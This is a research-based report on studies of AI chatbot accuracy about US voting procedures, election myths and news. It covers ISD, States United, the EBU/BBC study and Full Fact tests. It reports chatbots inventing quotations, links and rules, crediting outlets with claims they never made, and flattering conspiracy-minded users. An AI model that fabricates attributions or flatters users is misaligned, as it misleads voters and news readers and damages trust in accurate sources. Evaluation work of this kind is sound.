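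| Code | When analysts used it | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, specific and clear | Correct, current and complete for what the voter asked | 71% | 55% |
| Ambiguous, hedging or incomplete | The core is right, but a voter who relied on it could have a ballot rejected, miss a deadline or be turned away | 16% | about 27% |
| Outdated | Presents a past election's details or a superseded law as current | 6% | 18% together with the next row |
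| Verifiably inaccurate | Contradicts the reference answer, treats a conditional outcome as automatic, or invents a rule, date, document or contact | 6% | |

The last three codes are for answers that are incomplete, outdated or false. A response could get only one code, so an outdated answer that also left out a deadline counts only as outdated. The real share of English answers that left out something important is therefore probably above 16 percent.

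According to de la Fuente and colleagues, the 12 percent of English answers that were outdated or inaccurate could meaningfully mislead voters and affect their ability to vote. The share of answers that could do this may be higher, because ISD's definition of an incomplete answer includes the risk of a rejected ballot. It may also be lower, because some of the false statements had little to do with the question. IFPG, which judged harm separately, found that 13.9 percent of the answers in its October sample were outdated or inaccurate, but that only 5.9 percent of the answers could make a voter miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

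Some of the errors ISD found were serious. Models repeatedly suggested that anyone could return another voter's ballot, although some states restrict this and violations can be crimes. Models also often answered that the witness to a Minnesota absentee ballot had to be a registered Minnesota voter or a notary. Any adult US citizen has been allowed to act as the witness since 2024, so a voter could have wasted time looking for a notary or given up. DeepSeek gave dates from 2024 on 15 occasions and treated 2025 as the current election cycle in 36 responses.

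Errors were concentrated in a few questions. On each of the four questions with the most errors, seven to nine of the 12 responses (six models in two languages) were outdated or inaccurate. One of these questions was whether an Ohio voter who had missed the deadline for changing an address could still vote. The answer depends on where the voter moved and which polling place they go to, but the models tended to reduce these conditions to a single instruction. Georgia had the lowest share of outdated or inaccurate answers, at 7 percent, and Ohio had the highest, at 28 percent.

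The next table shows the share of answers that were accurate and complete. ISD did not give Gemini's Spanish figure in its main results, but its other statements imply that the figure was between 60 and 64 percent.

| Model | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | 60–64% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63% | 40% |
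| Muse Spark | 61% | 38% |

Each English figure comes from 150 responses. If those were a random sample of voters' questions, the margin of error for the lower four models would be about 8 percentage points, so the order of those four is unreliable. The gap between them and the top two is too wide to be due to chance. Results for one model in one state are much less reliable, since they come from only 30 responses in the two languages combined, and one answer changes the figure by more than 3 points.

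Neither the number of citations nor the kind of source explains why the top two chatbots did well. GPT-5.5 gave the fewest citations, 867, with 95 percent to government sites. Gemini gave the most, 2,648, with only 38 percent to government sites.

Among the five models for which ISD had cost data, more expensive models tended to give more complete answers. An average GPT-5.5 response cost 17.5 cents and an average DeepSeek response 1.7 cents. De la Fuente and colleagues conclude that voters who do not pay for premium models are more likely to get poor guidance. Five models is a very small sample for that conclusion. ISD also tested only the default models that consumers can use for free, so it never compared a free model with a paid one from the same company.

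### Answers in Spanish

Spanish speakers got about 23 percent fewer accurate and complete answers. The share fell by 16 percentage points, from 71 to 55 percent, which ISD's summary wrongly calls a 16 percent decline. Around 10 of the 16 points came from answers that were correct on the main point but incomplete, and the other 6 from outdated or inaccurate answers.

The gap between English and Spanish answers was widest on one of the simplest questions, whether people can vote by mail in a given state. The models answered it accurately and completely 77 percent of the time in English and 42 percent of the time in Spanish. Muse Spark gave a complete Spanish answer only for Arizona, and DeepSeek only for Colorado and Michigan. The Spanish answers were at least as long as the English ones, so shorter answers do not explain the gap.

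Skipped searches probably explain part of the 16-point gap. When ISD asked chatbots about contested claims, one in six Spanish responses had no links, compared with about 3 percent in English. Answers to practical questions were rarely complete when they had no links, least of all in Spanish. If the models skipped searches as often on practical questions as on contested claims, this would account for roughly half of the gap. The other half would need a different explanation, such as searches that return fewer Spanish pages or loose translations of legal terms.

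When IFPG asked chatbots voting questions in Spanish about Arizona, Nevada and Texas, 32 percent of attempts ended in a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14 percent for the same questions in English. Only 15 percent of the citations to official sources in answers to the Spanish questions led to a page in Spanish, so readers would often have needed English to check an answer.

### No errors and much left out

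The error rates States United measured fell from 6.9 percent for Google and 8.2 percent for ChatGPT in autumn 2025 to zero for both in early 2026. The two rounds are not strictly comparable. In the first, researchers asked how to register and when the primary and general elections were in six states. In the second, they asked about more subjects, including mail voting and candidates, but in only three states.

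The finding of zero errors also rests on fewer answers than the total of 402 suggests. The averages that States United published imply that about 160 of the responses were only lists of links from Google, which leaves about 240 written answers that could have contained an error. Even so, finding no errors in 240 answers would be unlikely if the true error rate were much above 1 percent, so the two products had become very accurate on these questions.

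Four months later, ISD found many errors in the same three states, including some by GPT-5.5. The most likely reason is that ISD's questions were harder. It asked how long an Arizona voter has to fix a mismatched signature, for instance, while States United asked when the general election was. GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers to only 70 percent of ISD's Arizona questions across both languages.

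In the States United test, the tools did worst on questions about candidates. ChatGPT's lists of candidates for governor left someone out 88.9 percent of the time, which the published breakdowns imply was 16 of 18 responses. The share was 35.7 percent for attorney general and 28.6 percent for secretary of state. Google's written summaries were incomplete between 43 and 44 percent of the time for each of the three offices. The number of candidates mattered a great deal. Every written answer about Arizona's crowded race for governor left someone out, compared with 44.4 percent of those about Pennsylvania's.

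States United calls this a structural limit of systems that retrieve information periodically, which may be too strong. A chatbot that opened the state's filing list when the voter asked would have access to the names the state had published. The test shows that these two products did not do this in early 2026, but a better search or a direct data feed could change that.

States United treats referral to the official state election site as the most important measure of usefulness. Google's written summaries mentioned the site 55.6 percent of the time. Its lists of links scored 0 percent because of the coding, since a list has no sentences in which to recommend a site. The lists that Google gave to users without an account still had an average of 1.6 links to state government pages, but without a written summary, those users had no indication of which link to open first.

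### How the 90 percent figure lost its definition

Forum AI reported that chatbot answers about elections "failed on accuracy, bias, or source selection 90% of the time", and Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) quoted the phrase in full. The same story reported that nearly 36 percent of the answers contained at least one factual error. About 54 percent therefore had no factual error but failed because Forum AI judged them biased or objected to a source.

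According to the headline of the Anchor Change post, AI tools were "wrong" 90 percent of the time, but that is two and a half times the rate of factual error that Forum AI measured. Even Grok, which had the most errors, made factual errors in only about 52 percent of its answers.

The 36 percent figure is also the more reliable of the two. Researchers can check a date against a record, but people disagree about what counts as a neutral answer to a political question, and Forum AI graded the answers with an AI model it had built with advice from experts. Anthropic said it would welcome a chance to review the underlying data and that it trains Claude to be politically even-handed. The other three companies did not comment.

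Coverage of the Washington Post's test made a similar slip. Schaul and Duncan reported that the chatbots did not identify the voter's congressional district 48 percent of the time. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) described this as chatbots "getting basic information wrong" at rates of up to 48 percent. A missing district is a serious gap in a voter guide, since the district determines which House race is on the ballot, but it is an omission rather than a false answer.

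The Post also found false statements. ChatGPT listed a US Senate race in Missouri that was not on the 2026 ballot, and Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office. The errors often came from websites that seemed to be partly AI-generated.

Smaller changes in wording matter too. Demos counted responses that contained errors, whereas Democracy Works refers to questions that chatbots "incorrectly answered". A long response with one wrong detail contains an error but might not count as an incorrect answer. In Time, *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported ISD's 29 percent figure more faithfully, describing nearly a third of answers as incomplete or outdated. This summary leaves out the word "inaccurate", but it doesn't imply that a third of the answers were false.

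### Test conditions and ordinary use

Most voters use a chatbot through its app or website. ISD tested five of the six models through developer interfaces, which may lack the instructions, filters and notices that a company adds to its consumer product. A test through the developer interface would miss, for example, the banner that directs Claude's users to TurboVote. Muse Spark had no comparable interface, so analysts entered the prompts by hand. Because of this difference, ISD warns against comparing Muse Spark's results directly with those of the other models.

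In IFPG's test, Claude was wrong or outdated in one of every three answers about voting, Copilot in one of four and ChatGPT in one of ten. If each product gave a similar number of answers, the remaining four (Gemini, Perplexity and Google's two AI search products) must have averaged about 7 percent wrong or outdated answers. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, McQue reported. IFPG replied that it had got comparable results on the web version. That weakens Anthropic's explanation but does not show how often an ordinary Claude user would have seen the same errors.

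ISD ran each prompt only once, so its totals over hundreds of responses are more reliable than any single result. It also started a new session for each prompt, whereas real users add details about themselves and ask follow-up questions. A follow-up might bring out the missing exception or lead to more errors, and ISD's design cannot show which happens more often.

ISD's failure rates are probably higher than a random sample of states would have produced. ISD picked several of its ten states because their rules had recently changed or were before the courts, and outdated web pages cause the most errors on such rules. But election offices and civic groups write far more for the public about voting than most agencies do about matters such as permits or appeals, and de la Fuente and colleagues warn that chatbots may do worse on less visible civic procedures.

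ISD collected its data in June, before the arrangements with Democracy Works could have had their full effect. The Post published its test in late October, when OpenAI and Anthropic were both promoting such partnerships, and still found invented races. But the partnerships mostly cover voting procedure, while the invented races concern who is on the ballot, so the Post's examples are poor evidence about whether chatbots' answers on deadlines improved.

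None of the published results compares using a chatbot with what voters would have done otherwise. Velez told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that few people would spend hours researching their choices at a county clerk's office. A year earlier he would have recommended an ordinary web search over a chatbot, but he thought the tools were becoming more accurate. Linzer, an outside commentator on the States United study in CyberScoop, still thought most people were better off going straight to local sources. Linzer's advice seems sound for a deadline or an ID rule, since the official page is usually one search away. But voters comparing a dozen candidates might otherwise guess, and a chatbot with an error rate of 10 percent could be an improvement. A study that gave the same questions to people with a search engine would help settle this.

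### Local procedure and well-known myths

Chatbots do much better when a user repeats a familiar claim about election fraud. ISD wrote five leading questions for each state, such as whether a voting machine can flip a vote in Minnesota. The models refuted the misleading claim in 91 percent of English responses and 89 percent of Spanish ones, so the gap between the languages nearly disappeared. They affirmed it in 4 of 300 English responses and 7 of 300 Spanish ones. Most of the remaining responses were ambiguous, and most of the ambiguous ones came from Muse Spark and Gemini. A language model classified the responses. Analysts checked 5 percent of the classifications and judged them to be between 92 and 100 percent accurate, so classification errors don't change the overall finding.

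Refutation rates measure accuracy imperfectly, because some leading questions contain a truth. Five of the six models failed to refute a question about "ballot harvesting", the collection of other people's ballots, in North Carolina. One of ISD's prompts on the subject starts from illegal harvesting in the state's 9th District in 2018, which did happen and led the state election board to order a new election. Another prompt asks how many other elections harvesting might have influenced undetected, which no record could refute. A hedged answer to either question may be right.

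The Brennan Center's researchers pushed the chatbots harder. They posed as people who sympathised with conspiracy theories, used claims they had found on X and elsewhere, and repeatedly questioned the chatbots' replies. Every chatbot disputed every theory. Norden told Hendrix that this surprised him, because chatbots tend to agree with their users. The chatbots did flatter users, often by praising their patriotism, but still presented the contrary evidence. This partly addresses a concern ISD raised about its own test, that models might give in during a longer conversation.

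The same responses often had smaller faults. One in three had a factual error, one in three had a broken link or misleading citation, and half had at least one of these problems, so about one in six had both. According to Norden, many of the broken links led to pages of the Justice Department and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA that the Trump administration had taken down.

Chatbots' greater success with myths than with local rules is what one would expect from how language models learn and search. Claims about rigged machines and mass fraud have circulated since at least 2020, and journalists, courts and officials have rebutted them many times. These rebuttals therefore appear often in training data, and searches find them too. News outlets supplied 40 percent of the citations in ISD's responses to leading questions, and de la Fuente and colleagues credit extensive fact-checking for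 the models' success. The rebuttals also change little from year to year or state to state, whereas a signature deadline may appear on only a handful of pages, some of which describe last year's law.

Part of the gap between myths and procedure comes from the scoring. A refutation counts as correct if its overall position is right, so "no, machines did not switch millions of votes" passes even if the answer also gets a date wrong. An answer about procedure fails if one date or exception is wrong or missing. The difference matters in the Brennan Center's results, where chatbots always took the right overall position but made a factual error in a third of their responses. If researchers graded refutations as strictly as ISD graded answers about mail ballots, the gap would shrink considerably.

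New falsehoods lack this history of rebuttal. Norden expects most of them to reuse old themes, such as ballots that turn up after the polls close, so chatbots' general knowledge should still help. That is plausible for claims about how elections work, but less so for claims about a particular candidate. On October 20, 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused the Senate nominee James Talarico of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated the video's falsehoods. Knowing how Texas counts votes would not have helped either tool recognise the accusation as false, and there may be no fact-check in the first hours of such a story.

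## How AI assistants report the news and credit news outlets

An answer about the news usually contains claims about journalism as well as events. The sentence "According to the BBC, the minister resigned over the leak" contains three claims: that the minister resigned over the leak, that the BBC reported the resignation, and that the BBC gave the leak as the reason. A resignation letter might show why the minister left. The BBC's archive would show whether it covered the story, but only the article would show what reason it gave.

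A chatbot can get any one of these wrong. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, gives examples of each in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study it ran with the BBC, and in the companion *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025).

Microsoft's Copilot relied on a 2023 article by the Canadian broadcaster CBC when it said that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined. It cited CBC accurately, but its answer was false because Sweden had joined in 2024.

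Google's Gemini explained the causes of the Los Angeles fires "according to CBC News", with an emphasis on climate change. None of its five links led to CBC, and CBC's journalists could not find the statements in their coverage outside interviews with experts. The point about climate change had support, since one link led to a research group's analysis of it, but the credit to CBC did not. (An outlet that never reported something cannot have reported it in a particular way, so this kind of error always makes the claim about wording false too.)

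Perplexity, a search chatbot, correctly reported that the BBC had quoted the head of the Unite union on a refuse workers' strike in Birmingham. But it changed her phrase "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions" and kept the quotation marks.

When a news report is forged, both the event it describes and the claim that the outlet reported it can be false. Euronews (2025) reported that six chatbots repeated as fact a claim that a Moldovan politician had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. The claim came from a fake report that imitated the Romanian outlet Digi24.

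### What 271 journalists found

The EBU study is one of the largest of its kind, and no later round seems to have replaced it. The EBU was still citing the study's figures in July 2026, when it called for rules on AI and news, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, each put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?". The study's organisers chose topics that most of the broadcasters had covered, and did not consider difficulty. Each prompt began with a request to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible.

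271 journalists rated 2,709 answers to these core questions without knowing which assistant had written them. They also rated 353 answers to optional local questions, which the headline figures exclude. They judged each answer's accuracy, sourcing and context, whether it separated opinion from fact, and whether it added opinions that a reader might attribute to the broadcaster.

An issue was "significant" if it materially affected that aspect of the answer. For accuracy, this meant errors that could materially mislead the reader, and smaller errors counted as "some issues". Of the answers, 45 percent had at least one significant issue and 81 percent had an issue of some kind. The next table shows the share of answers with significant issues. The figures for facts, and some of those for quotations and context, come from the EBU's published counts.

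| Assistant | Any kind | Sourcing | Facts, apart from quotations | Quotations, where there were any | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 11% | 10% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 11% | 10% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 4% | 23% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 20% | 13% |
| All four | 45% | 31% | 17% | 12% | 14% |

The EBU's own figure for answers with significant accuracy problems, 20 percent, covers both facts and quotations. The four assistants were almost level on that measure, at 18 to 22 percent, and Gemini had the fewest serious factual errors outside quotations. Gemini's 76 percent rate of significant issues of any kind is mostly due to sourcing. It gave no link to a specific page in 42 percent of its answers, which counted as a significant issue, and in 54 percent it credited sources in a way that was wrong or impossible to check. No other assistant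 had this crediting problem in more than 4 percent of answers. Without Gemini, the overall share of answers with a significant issue would have been about 34 percent instead of 45.

Some errors were obvious. In one answer to the Dutch broadcaster NOS, Copilot wrote both that Francis was the current pope and that he had died on April 21, 2025. Other errors would be hard to notice. ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events in 2024, or about 11 percent. According to the cited source, researchers had enough data to study only 29 of the events, so the share was 25 of 29, or 86 percent. In an answer about a man whose murder conviction a court had quashed, ChatGPT wrote that Merseyside Police reopened the investigation after his exoneration. According to the BBC article it cited, the police had reopened it during his appeal. The BBC's evaluator called the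 answer "materially unfair" to the force.

Excluding sourcing problems, the share of answers with significant issues ranged from 9 percent, for a question about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, to 48 percent, for one about whether Trump was starting a trade war. Even "Is Türkiye in the EU?" had a rate of 18 percent. The assistants rarely answered with just "no", and each sentence they added could introduce a mistake.

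### Objections to the study

The broadcasters were judging how AI products treated their own work, and they have an interest in the result because they want more control over how AI companies use their journalism. CBC/Radio-Canada is among the Canadian media organisations suing OpenAI. Hiding the assistants' names prevented favouritism between products, but the journalists still knew a machine had written every answer. The study did not mix in human-written summaries, so it cannot show how many significant issues the same journalists would have found in one another's work.

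This objection is strongest for criteria that require judgment, such as context, and weak for errors anyone can check, such as the one about the dead pope. Coordinators also checked whether the evidence supported each significant issue, which should have removed some exaggerated complaints.

It is harder to rule out that some broadcasters judged more strictly than others. The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26 percent at one broadcaster to 67 percent at another. With about 120 answers each, chance would explain perhaps 10 or 15 points of that gap. Each broadcaster rated only its own set of answers, so there is no way to tell how much of the rest came from stricter judges and how much from worse answers in some languages.

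The wording of the prompts probably made Gemini look worse. The EBU acknowledges that Gemini may have written "according to Radio France" because the prompt asked for Radio France's reporting, and few ordinary users make such a request. Two other features of the test probably helped the assistants. Many of the broadcasters normally block AI companies' crawlers but lifted the blocks for the test, and the organisers had to finalise the questions well in advance, which excluded most developing stories.

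The EBU chose free versions because most people use them, so the objection to testing them matters only for people who pay. The age of the models matters more, because ChatGPT was running on GPT-4o and Gemini on 2.5 Flash, and newer models have since replaced both. In ISD's June 2026 test on voting, Gemini 3.5 Flash gave more citations than any other model. ISD used a developer interface and different questions, but its result suggests that Gemini no longer typically leaves out links as it did in 2025.

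The BBC is the only broadcaster with two rounds of results. The share of answers with significant issues fell from 51 percent in December 2024 to 37 percent about six months later, a drop too large to be chance. The drop is more impressive because the BBC used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round and free ones in the second. Serious accuracy problems fell only from 31 to 25 percent, which could be chance, and ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve on accuracy. The 45 percent figure describes the products of mid-2025. Today's figure is probably lower, perhaps much lower for sourcing, but no one has measured it in the same way.

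### Crediting outlets with things they did not publish

The EBU's toolkit sorts the errors into categories, and nine of them concern who said or published something.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Invented quotation | Gemini quoted a description of Hungary's Viktor Orbán as "Putin's bridgehead in the EU", which was not in the cited source |
| Altered quotation | ChatGPT quoted Canada's Justin Trudeau on a "stupid trade war", but his words were "It's a very stupid thing to do" |
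| Wrong speaker | ChatGPT credited President Zelensky with a phrase that the cited article attributed to his economy minister |
| Misattributed opinion | Gemini listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among Orbán's critics |
| Source lacks the claim | Perplexity claimed that the German news programme *Tagesschau* describes Orbán's rule as authoritarian, which the cited page does not do |
| Invented link | ChatGPT cited articles by the Portuguese broadcaster RTP that never existed |
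| False "no coverage" | Perplexity claimed that RTP had nothing on a topic it had covered |
| Credit without a link | Gemini credited "DW and other sources" for an answer that used no page from the German broadcaster DW |
| Agency copy | Perplexity wrote "According to RTBF" of reports that the Belgian broadcaster had taken mostly from news agencies |

Both RTP errors occurred in answers to the same question, why people hate Tesla. A reader who used ChatGPT might have concluded that RTP had deleted its articles, while a reader who used Perplexity might have concluded that RTP had ignored the story.

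The error about SVT matters for a different reason. SVT had reported what Orbán's critics think, but Gemini attributed their views to SVT itself. That is a false claim about a broadcaster with a duty to be impartial, even if every criticism of Orbán in the answer is fair.

Trudeau's altered quotation shows how such an error can start with journalists' wording. Several news outlets had reported that he denounced a "stupid" trade war, with only that one word in quotation marks, and Radio-Canada's evaluator thought ChatGPT's version probably came from these reports. The reports summarized him fairly, but ChatGPT put the journalists' words inside the quotation marks too.

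Crediting RTBF for news agency copy is a borderline case, because RTBF did publish the reports. "According to RTBF" mainly misleads readers who are counting sources. If two broadcasters run the same dispatch from the news agency AFP, an answer that cites both appears to have two pieces of evidence but has only one.

Perplexity also mistook a lack of coverage by the Georgian broadcaster GPB for a report that something hadn't happened. It found nothing on GPB's website, 1tv.ge, about Elon Musk giving a Nazi salute, and concluded that "according to 1tv.ge" he had not given one.

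Of the answers that used a participating broadcaster as a source, 15 percent significantly misrepresented its content, and 6 percent added opinions that a reader could have taken for the broadcaster's own. Such errors may reduce trust in the outlets. In a BBC survey, 42 percent of adults said they would trust the original source less if an AI summary of its news contained mistakes. Few readers are likely to find out whether the assistant or the outlet was at fault, since journalists in the EBU study reported that checking a single answer could take several hours.

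### Repeating early falsehoods

Breaking news is hard for chatbots because their training data contains nothing about the event, and a search in the first hours may find more rumours than reporting. During the Israel-Iran conflict in June 2025, a false claim spread that flight-tracking data showed Chinese cargo planes taking military aid to Iran. Six days later NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked 11 chatbots about the claim, and six repeated it as fact. The automated accounts of Perplexity and Grok on X, which people often ask for fact-checks, also wrongly confirmed it.

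NewsGuard regularly tests chatbots on false claims in the news. In its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year*, chatbots repeated a falsehood in 35 percent of responses in August 2025, almost twice the rate of a year earlier. Over the same year, non-answers fell from 31 percent of responses to zero. NewsGuard attributes both changes to web search, which led chatbots to answer questions they had previously declined. But if all the other responses rebutted the false claim, rebuttals also rose, from about half of responses to 65 percent.

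By January 2026 the rate was a little over 28 percent, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). NewsGuard's prompts include leading questions and requests from people posing as propagandists, so these are not everyday error rates (*Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*). The type of product also matters. In an August 2026 test described in Huo's NPR article *AI chatbots may be better than search engines in guarding against foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots mostly debunked foreign falsehoods and AI search summaries did worse.

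An early report can also mislead without being false. After the 2025 earthquake in Myanmar, the US Geological Survey's forecasting model gave a 35 percent probability that between 10,000 and 100,000 people had died. Months later, several assistants still mentioned that range when asked about the death toll, without making clear that it was a forecast from the first hours. In the EBU study, 47 percent of the answers to that question had significant issues other than sourcing.

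### Before and after a fact-check

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested how AI assistants answer questions about a claim before and after reliable information appears. From February 2026, its reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were checking and put it to three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT just before publishing the fact-check, then again once it was online.

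In August, Full Fact reported 39 major errors from the first five months, 33 of them from before publication and six from after. Many involve more than one model, so the list contains 67 wrong answers. Most concern pictures and video. For example, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro mistook a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane for a real one. Grok and ChatGPT also misidentified a fire in Glasgow as one in Tel Aviv.

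Publishing a fact-check often helped, though it can only help if the system finds it and the model relies on it. Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture answered correctly afterwards, and in several other cases a model cited Full Fact's article in its new answer. But two Gemini models still treated an AI-generated picture of Earth as a photograph from the Artemis II mission.

Full Fact did not publish the number of questions it asked, so its results give no error rate. It also tested only claims that were suspicious enough to check. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date and that Full Fact had accessed them through a developer channel. The newest of the three, Gemini 3.1 Pro, appears in only seven of the 33 errors from before publication, compared with 23 for Grok. Google also said that Gemini's website consistently debunked the same claims when the company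 retested them. But Google ran the retest after Full Fact contacted it, when fact-checks were already available, so the retest cannot show how the website would have answered earlier.

OpenAI also objected to the use of a developer interface and pointed out that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the image or video files. A model that could not open a link would have had little information about the image or video. This may explain why two models described a fake picture of a political rally as the back of a bus and a car boot sale, though it would have been better to say that they could not see the picture.

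Consumer products have made similar mistakes. The Independent carried an earlier Full Fact report that the AI overview in Google Lens, an image search tool, had linked a video to a stabbing attack on a train near Huntingdon. The clip did not show the attack and was almost certainly AI-generated.

### Denying real events

Chatbots sometimes make the opposite mistake and reject true news. One question in the EBU study was why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, after a spacecraft fault stretched an eight-day mission to more than nine months. Gemini told the Portuguese broadcaster RTP that this was "a misconception" and suggested that science fiction films might have confused the user. It gave the Finnish broadcaster Yle a very similar answer.

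An outdated answer, such as naming the previous pope, gives the user old information. Denying that a recent event happened also tells users who are right that they are wrong, which may lead them to distrust accurate reporting. Some errors fall between the two. In May 2025, Gemini and ChatGPT each described Donald Trump's re-election as a possibility, six months after he had won. When asked who had won Portugal's parliamentary election, Copilot gave the 2024 result and omitted the election held a month before the question.

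The most likely cause of these outdated answers is the training cutoff. Web search does not always make up for it, because a model can retrieve the newer fact and still fail to use it. Gemini gave a wrong answer about Trump while citing a White House page with the right information. Copilot retrieved the date of the pope's death but still called him the current pope.

In 2026, Full Fact asked Grok whether Keir Starmer had banned Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, from the UK. Grok correctly answered that he had not, but invented a remark by Mamdani about Britain's "moral compass". After Full Fact published its article, Grok dropped the invented remark but claimed that Mamdani was not the mayor. Mamdani had won the election in November 2025, months after the release of Grok 4, so a training cutoff is again a plausible explanation for the second error.

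AI assistants can also mistake real footage for fake. Gemini 3.1 Pro called a genuine video of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates AI-generated, and repeated the claim after the fact-check appeared. The fire was years old, so a training cutoff can't explain the error. The video was circulating with a false caption, and Gemini may have correctly treated the video as suspect but misidentified the footage as the fake part.

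### Political lean in unsupported sentences

When a chatbot adds a sentence of its own to a summary of an article, readers may credit it to the outlet. If such additions lean in one political direction, they could distort how readers see the news and the outlet. In *Directional Hallucinations*, Wang, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) tested this with 21,727 US political news articles from 2012 to 2022, which experts had labelled left, centre or right.

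Llama 3 8B wrote a neutral question about each article, and four models, including Llama, answered it using only the article. A program called ANAH-v2 then compared each sentence of the answers with the article. A sentence counted as a hallucination if the article contradicted it or did not support it, even if it was true. The hallucination rate was 7.8 percent for GPT-4o-mini, about 14 percent for Llama and Mistral 7B, and 21.3 percent for DeepSeek 7B.

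A second program classified the unsupported sentences as left- or right-leaning, leaving out those from centrist articles. It labelled 67.5 percent of them left-leaning, and 63.2 percent of those from right-leaning articles. Wang and colleagues compared these shares with an even split using a measure of effect size called Cohen's h:

h = 2 arcsin √0.675 − 2 arcsin √0.5 ≈ 0.36

For right-leaning articles, h was 0.27. By convention, an h of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium, so both effects are modest, but with this many sentences neither is due to chance.

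The apparent lean may come from the classifier rather than the additions. The classifier was trained on whole articles, on which its F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) was 0.74 out of 1, but here it classified single sentences. If it tends to label short, neutral sentences as left-leaning, it would produce this result even if the additions had no lean. Wang and colleagues argue that random mistakes would only hide a lean, but they acknowledge that they cannot rule out mistakes that favour one side. It would be better to compare the classifier's labels for the additions with its labels for the supported sentences in the same answers than with an even split.

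The published figures give some reason for doubt, because they imply that the classifier labelled about 70 percent of the additions to left-leaning articles as left-leaning, only 7 points more than for additions to right-leaning articles. Either the models' additions had little to do with the articles, or the classifier could barely distinguish left-leaning from right-leaning text when given a single sentence.

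The study has firmer evidence on when models add unsupported material. For the three models other than GPT-4o-mini, the team measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next words. Entropy averaged 0.64 in unsupported sentences and 0.32 in supported ones, which fits Kalai and colleagues' account of hallucination as guessing under uncertainty. Higher entropy was also associated with more left-leaning additions in DeepSeek and Llama, but not in Mistral. All four models are small or old by 2026 standards, and no comparable test covers the assistants people now use for news.

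## Whether the cited page supports the answer

A chatbot's links let readers check an answer without searching themselves, but only if the linked pages support it. For example, a chatbot might say that Arizona moved its 2026 primary from August 4 to July 21 and give a link labelled as the state's election calendar. A reader can apply four tests to that link, each stricter than the last.

| Test | What counts as a pass |
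|---|---|
| Existence | The link opens a page |
| Identity | The page is the state's 2026 calendar, not another year's or another site's |
| Relevance | The page covers the date of the primary |
| Full support | The page gives both the old date and the new one |

A calendar that lists only July 21 would be relevant but would support only half the claim.

A page can pass all four tests and still be wrong. Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast host, published a page saying he had won a hot-dog-eating championship that he had made up. A day later Google's AI answer repeated the claim, according to the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of a New York Times article. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI research tools, found no benchmark that traces a claim through its citation to the supporting passage and also checks whether the source is reliable.

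### Supported statements and supporting citations

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defined two measures that later studies have adopted or adapted. Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. The invented answer below has four statements and five links, A to E.

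| Statement | Links | What the pages contain |
|---|---|---|
| Election Day is November 3, 2026 | A | A gives the date |
| Arizona voters have until November 8 to fix a signature | B, C | B gives the deadline, C only an older one |
| Arizona moved its primary from August 4 to July 21 | D, E | D gives only the old date, E only the new one |
| Voters can hand in a mail ballot in person | None | |

The links support three of the four statements, so recall is 75 percent. Four of the five links count as support, so precision is 80 percent. D and E both count because they support their statement only together. If B had given only part of the signature rule and another link had given all of it, B would not have counted.

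A chatbot can raise one measure while lowering the other. Deleting every link except A would raise precision to 100 percent but lower recall to 25 percent. Adding 20 irrelevant links would leave recall at 75 percent but lower precision to 16 percent.

In early 2023, Liu and colleagues had human annotators check the citations of four search chatbots, including Bing Chat and Perplexity. On average, citations fully supported 51.5 percent of sentences (recall), and 74.5 percent of citations supported the sentence they were attached to (precision). These figures are now out of date. Liu and colleagues also found that answers people rated as more helpful tended to have less accurate citations. Their explanation is that a chatbot that copies closely from its sources cites them accurately but includes more irrelevant material.

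### Oumi's test of Google's AI Overviews

The AI start-up Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews for The New York Times. In October 2025 and again in February 2026, it ran Google searches for the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, which developers mostly use to test a model's memory. Software captured each AI Overview and the passages it cited. Oumi used GPT-5 to judge whether the overview answered the question correctly, and its own detector, HallOumi++, to judge whether the passages supported each claim.

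| | October 2025 (Gemini 2) | February 2026 (Gemini 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 85% | 91% |
| Correct answers not fully supported | 37% | 56% |
| Correct and fully supported, of all answers | about 54% | 39% |

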